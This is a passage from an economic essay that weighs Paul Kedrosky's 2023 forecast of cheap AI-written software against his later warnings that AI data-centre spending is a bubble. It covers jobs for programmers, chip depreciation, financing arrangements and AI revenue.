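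The pattern remains when the economists exclude computer occupations, so the 19% isn't a figure for programmers either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, describes a notable fall in employment among the youngest software developers since 2022, while employment among older developers held roughly steady or grew. Rising interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some of the early decline.

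The timing is similar for advertised vacancies. Malo and colleagues report that the job site Indeed's index of postings for software developers stood at 234 in February 2022 and had dropped to 143 when ChatGPT came out that November. It is now at 78. Nearly three-fifths of the decline therefore happened before ChatGPT's release, and postings have risen by 16% since January 2025. Software publishers employed about 653,000 people in August 2026, less than 2% below their peak.

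Experienced programmers have kept their jobs partly because AI still needs a lot of direction. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This was true even though DeepMind has some of the best models in the world and engineers who know how to use them. Steering may take far less time than typing did, but the 88% figure doesn't measure the time saved.

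Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by changing how many people they employ and had mostly left base salaries alone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) notes that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. Those can be a large part of what a programmer at a big technology company earns. The finding also covers exposed occupations in general, not programmers specifically. There hasn't been a broad loss of programming jobs, though beginners have clearly had a harder time. No one has measured whether AI has reduced programmers' total pay, but code has become much cheaper without any visible cut in their salaries, because a programmer on the same salary can now produce far more of it.

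## How does the essay fit with Kedrosky's warnings of an AI bubble?

Since July 2025 Kedrosky has argued that spending on AI data centres is a bubble. This is mostly compatible with the 2023 essay, in which he expected AI to release a wave of innovation, because a technology can benefit its users while the people who paid to build it lose money. He and Norlin did change their minds earlier, between March and August 2023, about whether the models of the time were good enough.

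### "Mostly crap"

On 23 August 2023 SK Ventures published *AI Isn't Good Enough*, in which Kedrosky and Norlin called current AI "mostly crap". This time they started from a shortage of workers. Kedrosky had seen a McDonald's offering a $1,000 signing bonus, and the two investors estimated that the American labour force would have had almost 5 million more people if it had kept growing in line with the economy. They thought AI had arrived at the perfect time, because it was the first automation that could do work people know how to do but can't describe step by step. But they complained that it did this work badly.

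They feared that the result would be what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation, which displaces many workers but raises productivity little. The two economists argue that automation always takes some tasks away from people. Workers as a whole can still gain if automation makes production so much cheaper that demand grows for the work people still do, or if new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

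Suppose a call centre pays a worker $5 to take a call and a chatbot can do it for $4.80. The company has a reason to replace the worker, but it saves only 20 cents, which won't pay for much new work elsewhere. If callers have to spend ten minutes finding a question the chatbot can handle, they probably lose more than the company gains. A chatbot that cost 20 cents a call would replace the same worker and save $4.80.

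Kedrosky and Norlin offered three questions for spotting so-so automation: whether it just shifts costs to consumers, whether its productivity gains are small compared with the displacement of workers, and whether it has weird and unintended side effects. Their examples were call centres, contract law and software. They wrote that AI was mostly producing "more crap and unmaintainable software" and wasn't democratising how people make software.

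In March the same two investors had been confident that AI could write almost any program. They had no data on code quality in March or in August. Later research supports part of the August complaint, since technical debt has grown in projects that adopt AI tools. But software is a poor example of so-so automation. So-so automation by definition displaces many workers, and there has been no broad loss of programming jobs.

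Confino (2023), in *Why current-generation A.I. is ‘mostly crap’*, contrasted their view with that of another venture investor, Marc Andreessen, who had written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Confino also cited McKinsey's estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year until 2040, though a gain at the bottom of that range would be fairly so-so.

Kedrosky and Norlin also claimed that AI was quickly reaching its limits. They thought the first wave of LLMs, which they dated from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, would end within a year or two. They were wrong, since the software tasks that models can handle have grown from minutes to many hours, by METR's estimates. In their defence, developers did start to run out of fresh text to train on, but they found other ways to train the same kind of model, and it kept improving.

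Their forecast of what would come next has done better. They expected a second wave, lasting until perhaps 2030, in which cheap chips would be everywhere and LLMs would become commodities, with competing models interchangeable and sellers unable to charge more than their rivals. Prices have certainly fallen. According to a news roundup that Edward Conard published in August 2026, the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, had dropped by more than 90% since 2023.

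Chips haven't become cheap, though. In *Do We Grow Software or Do We Design It?*, the investor Tunguz expects GPUs, the chips that train and run most models, to stay expensive while companies race to build data centres. Kedrosky and Norlin also thought giant models would soon seem as quaint as mainframe computers, but that hasn't happened.

### Kedrosky's case for a bubble

Kedrosky and Norlin published one more post in 2023, "Embracing the Ouroboros", in October. Kedrosky's warnings about a bubble came almost two years later, and he wrote them without Norlin. In *Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy*, a July 2025 piece that Willison (2025) quoted, he compared AI capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and their chips, with past spending on railways. He estimated that AI capex had reached around 20% of the railway peak as a share of GDP and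 was still rising.

He also passed on another analyst's guess that AI capex might equal about 2% of American GDP that year. That figure included a multiplier for the further spending that an investment sets off. If the multiplier was two, direct spending was only about 1% of GDP.

The numbers soon grew. In August, Kedrosky (2025), in *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything*, compared AI spending to a golden retriever left alone in a room full of food bowls. By December, he had told the economist Paul Krugman, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (Krugman, 2025), that spending had probably been running at over $1 trillion a year. That looks too high, because Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, cites a forecast of just over $700 billion for the whole of 2026, when companies were spending much more than in early 2025.

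Kedrosky told Thompson that AI spending makes up 50% to 80% of American GDP growth, depending on the quarter and the numbers used. Others get a very different answer, partly because of imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys $10 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians then subtract that $10 billion as imports.

Goldman Sachs's chief economist concluded that AI had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to *The AI Bubble*. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also doubts that capital spending on AI has been holding up the economy. He thinks rising share prices have done more than data centres to support spending. But *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analysis by the research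 firm Pantheon Macroeconomics in which companies' investment in equipment would be shrinking without AI. AI could be sustaining equipment investment while adding little to growth if much of the equipment is imported.

Kedrosky's own account gives another reason to doubt the 50% to 80% figure. He told Krugman that AI is taking so much capital that manufacturers in other industries can hardly raise any. If so, some of that money would have gone to those manufacturers without the AI boom, and growth wouldn't have fallen by AI's full share. In any case, AI's share of growth helps in judging how much a crash would hurt, but is little help in predicting one.

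The way companies pay for data centres bears more directly on Kedrosky's warnings of a bubble. He described to Krugman a common arrangement in which a technology company such as Meta and an outside lender set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the data centre. The lender provides the money, the technology company pays to use the building, and investors buy securities backed by those payments. The investors don't much care what happens inside the building because they trust Meta to pay.

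Some data centre leases require a technology company that leaves early to pay the present value of its remaining rent. The lender then gets its money back sooner and can fund another data centre, which Kedrosky sees as an incentive to make bad loans. But the clause protects the lender only while the tenant can afford to pay. Kedrosky also thinks circular deals make demand look larger than it is, as when Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, invests in a company that uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

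Kedrosky calls the result a "rational bubble", in which each decision makes sense by itself but together they produce more data centres than customers will pay for. A property developer sees a tenant with excellent credit, a lender sees a safe income, and a technology company sees a chance to be one of the two or three survivors in a huge market. He told Thompson that this boom is the first to combine all four causes of America's worst infrastructure bubbles: loose credit, real estate, new technology and government policy.

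### How long the chips last

Kedrosky wrote in July 2025 that "These are not railroads", because data centres need new hardware so often. He has since compared a data centre full of GPUs to a warehouse full of bananas, because both lose value quickly. Owners must earn back this loss of value, called depreciation, before they make any profit. On $100 billion of assets, that means earning back $5 billion a year if the assets last twenty years, or $20 billion a year if they last five.

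A data centre contains both short-lived equipment and longer-lived buildings, and Kedrosky puts equipment at 65% to 70% of the cost. If companies spend $700 billion in one year, with 65% going on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last twenty, they have to earn about $103 billion a year to recover that spending, on top of what they pay for electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts only two and a half years, they have to earn about $194 billion a year while it lasts.

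Kedrosky says a GPU runs for roughly two and a half years before it fails. He thinks heat often destroys chips before better ones come out, which is when people usually assume they lose their value. Training a model runs chips at full capacity day and night, while answering users' requests strains them less. He compares the two to putting 50 hours on a car by racing it and by driving it to church on Sundays.

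But his figures are inconsistent. He also told Krugman that a data centre with 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs should expect one to fail every three or four hours, which implies that the average chip would last between three and a half and nine years. And he expects companies to do less training, which by his own reasoning would make their chips last longer.

Falling prices may be a bigger problem than heat. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach notes that cheaper AI may attract more customers but gives expensive hardware less time to earn back its cost. When the price of a token falls by 90%, a chip has to produce ten times as many tokens to bring in the same money. Dubach adds that companies can raise their reported profits now by assuming that servers last longer, although nobody agrees on how large this effect is.

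### The case against a bubble

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the comparison with the 1990s, when telecom companies laid large amounts of fibre-optic cable that sat unused. Dong Jing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes him as saying that this "dark" fibre was speculative, whereas customers today have bought almost every GPU before it is made. Casado had seen auctions for thousands of GPUs go on for days, and a colleague said GPU prices had started rising again after a long fall. Andreessen Horowitz was launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

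Advance orders show that the builders of data centres want chips, but not that they will earn enough from them. Companies also paid for fibre-optic cable that then went unused. The rise in GPU prices is better evidence. If old chips are holding their value, they aren't losing it as quickly as the comparison with bananas suggests.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, which Xinhua reported in November 2026, is limited as evidence in the same way. It shows enormous demand for chips and a very good return for Nvidia's shareholders. But that revenue is an expense for Nvidia's customers, who have to earn it back.

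The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market that month. That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and share prices are high in every bubble. But it lets Anthropic raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing, which makes a debt crisis less likely.

Revenue from AI users is the most direct evidence, and it changed Thompson's mind. He had been sure that AI was a bubble because he expected spending to outrun revenue. Then Anthropic and OpenAI released new agents in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months. Dong also reported investors' claim that AI revenue had reached $100 billion in four years, while online business software had taken fifteen years to reach that level.

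That is still far less than the builders need. J.P. Morgan estimated that the industry would need to bring in about $650 billion a year to earn a 10% return on its capital spending, according to *The AI Bubble*, and spending has kept growing. Conard cites research by the insurer Allianz that found a gap of nearly 46% between the growth of AI investment and the growth of AI sales, compared with 32% in the telecom bust of 2001. But sales normally lag behind investment during a buildout, so a gap alone doesn't prove that companies are building too much.

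Lenders have become more nervous. Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, noted in late October that the price of insurance against default by several AI companies had soared since the summer, especially for Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He predicted that expensive loans and local opposition to data centres would force companies to cancel or postpone many projects. He thought this might let the bubble deflate slowly instead of bursting.

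Whether AI is a bubble depends largely on how much it changes the economy. The economists Wachter and Wachter used industry forecasts to build scenarios in which AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. The builders could easily lose money at the bottom of that range, while near the top even $1 trillion a year of investment might be too little. Kedrosky's "no question" is too confident given so wide a range.

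### Cheap code and ruined investors

Kedrosky separates the value of AI from the returns on data centres. He told Thompson that AI is "an incredibly important technology" and that calling the construction a bubble is very different from saying that the models don't work. By his account, about half of the track that American railway companies laid in the peak years was later abandoned, and there were repeated financial crashes. Yet railways helped to settle the West, and in 1900 they still made up around 60% of the American stock market by value. Krugman recalled that everything the telecom company Qwest promised about fibre in its 1990s advertisements came true, but "not for Qwest".

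Applying this to the 2023 essay requires only an easy inference. The essay's argument about cheap software doesn't require whoever pays for the computers to make a profit, and low prices may even prevent them from making one. Kedrosky told Krugman that people will probably end up running AI free on their phones, and that small, cheap models will take work away from large data centres. People who want software would benefit greatly from this, even though it would badly hurt anyone who had borrowed to build a data centre.

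A crash can also make a service cheaper for a while. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre and goes bankrupt, and another company buys it for $20 million. The new owner has much less to earn back, so it can charge customers much less. Buyers of bankrupt fibre networks could keep their prices low for decades. But if the chips have three years of use left, customers get three years of cheap computing before the owner has to buy new chips at full price. The building and its power supply would remain, but Kedrosky points out that they are the smaller part of the cost.

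Code would probably stay cheap even without investors' subsidies. If investors had been covering nine-tenths of the true cost, the coding job that benn priced at 11 cents would cost $1.10, or about half a minute of a San Francisco engineer's time.

Kedrosky's view of how good models are at software is again roughly what it was in March 2023. He told Krugman that LLMs are "loose grammar engines" and that hardly any subject could be better for training them than software. His reason was that a small mistake breaks a program, which gives a clear signal, while a small change to an English sentence often makes no difference. He also said that progress was slowing sharply in almost every other field and that LLMs were near an architectural dead end. This second claim about limits has held up no better than the first, since models have kept improving quickly in mathematics and science as well as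 in software.

The one real conflict between the essay and the bubble argument is over who will write software. In 2023 Kedrosky and Norlin expected that anybody would be able to produce it about as easily as speaking. In December 2025 Kedrosky told Krugman that coding already accounted for a large part of data centres' work. He thought the idea that everyone on earth would write software with AI tools "seems unrealistic", so he couldn't see where enough new demand would come from. By March 2026, according to Thompson's summary, he was suggesting that the surge in revenue from coding agents might be a sugar high that would fade once most software engineers had them.

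If the essay was right about a huge unmet demand for software, however, engineers are only the first customers. Clerks, shopkeepers and everyone else with a monthly chore to automate would come next, and their demand could help to fill the data centres. Spending on AI seems to have plenty of room to grow. The average American company spends $12 per employee a month on it, while the top 1% spend $7,000, according to figures that Dong reported from the same investors. If Kedrosky still believes his 2023 forecast, he should be less sure that demand for computing will run out.
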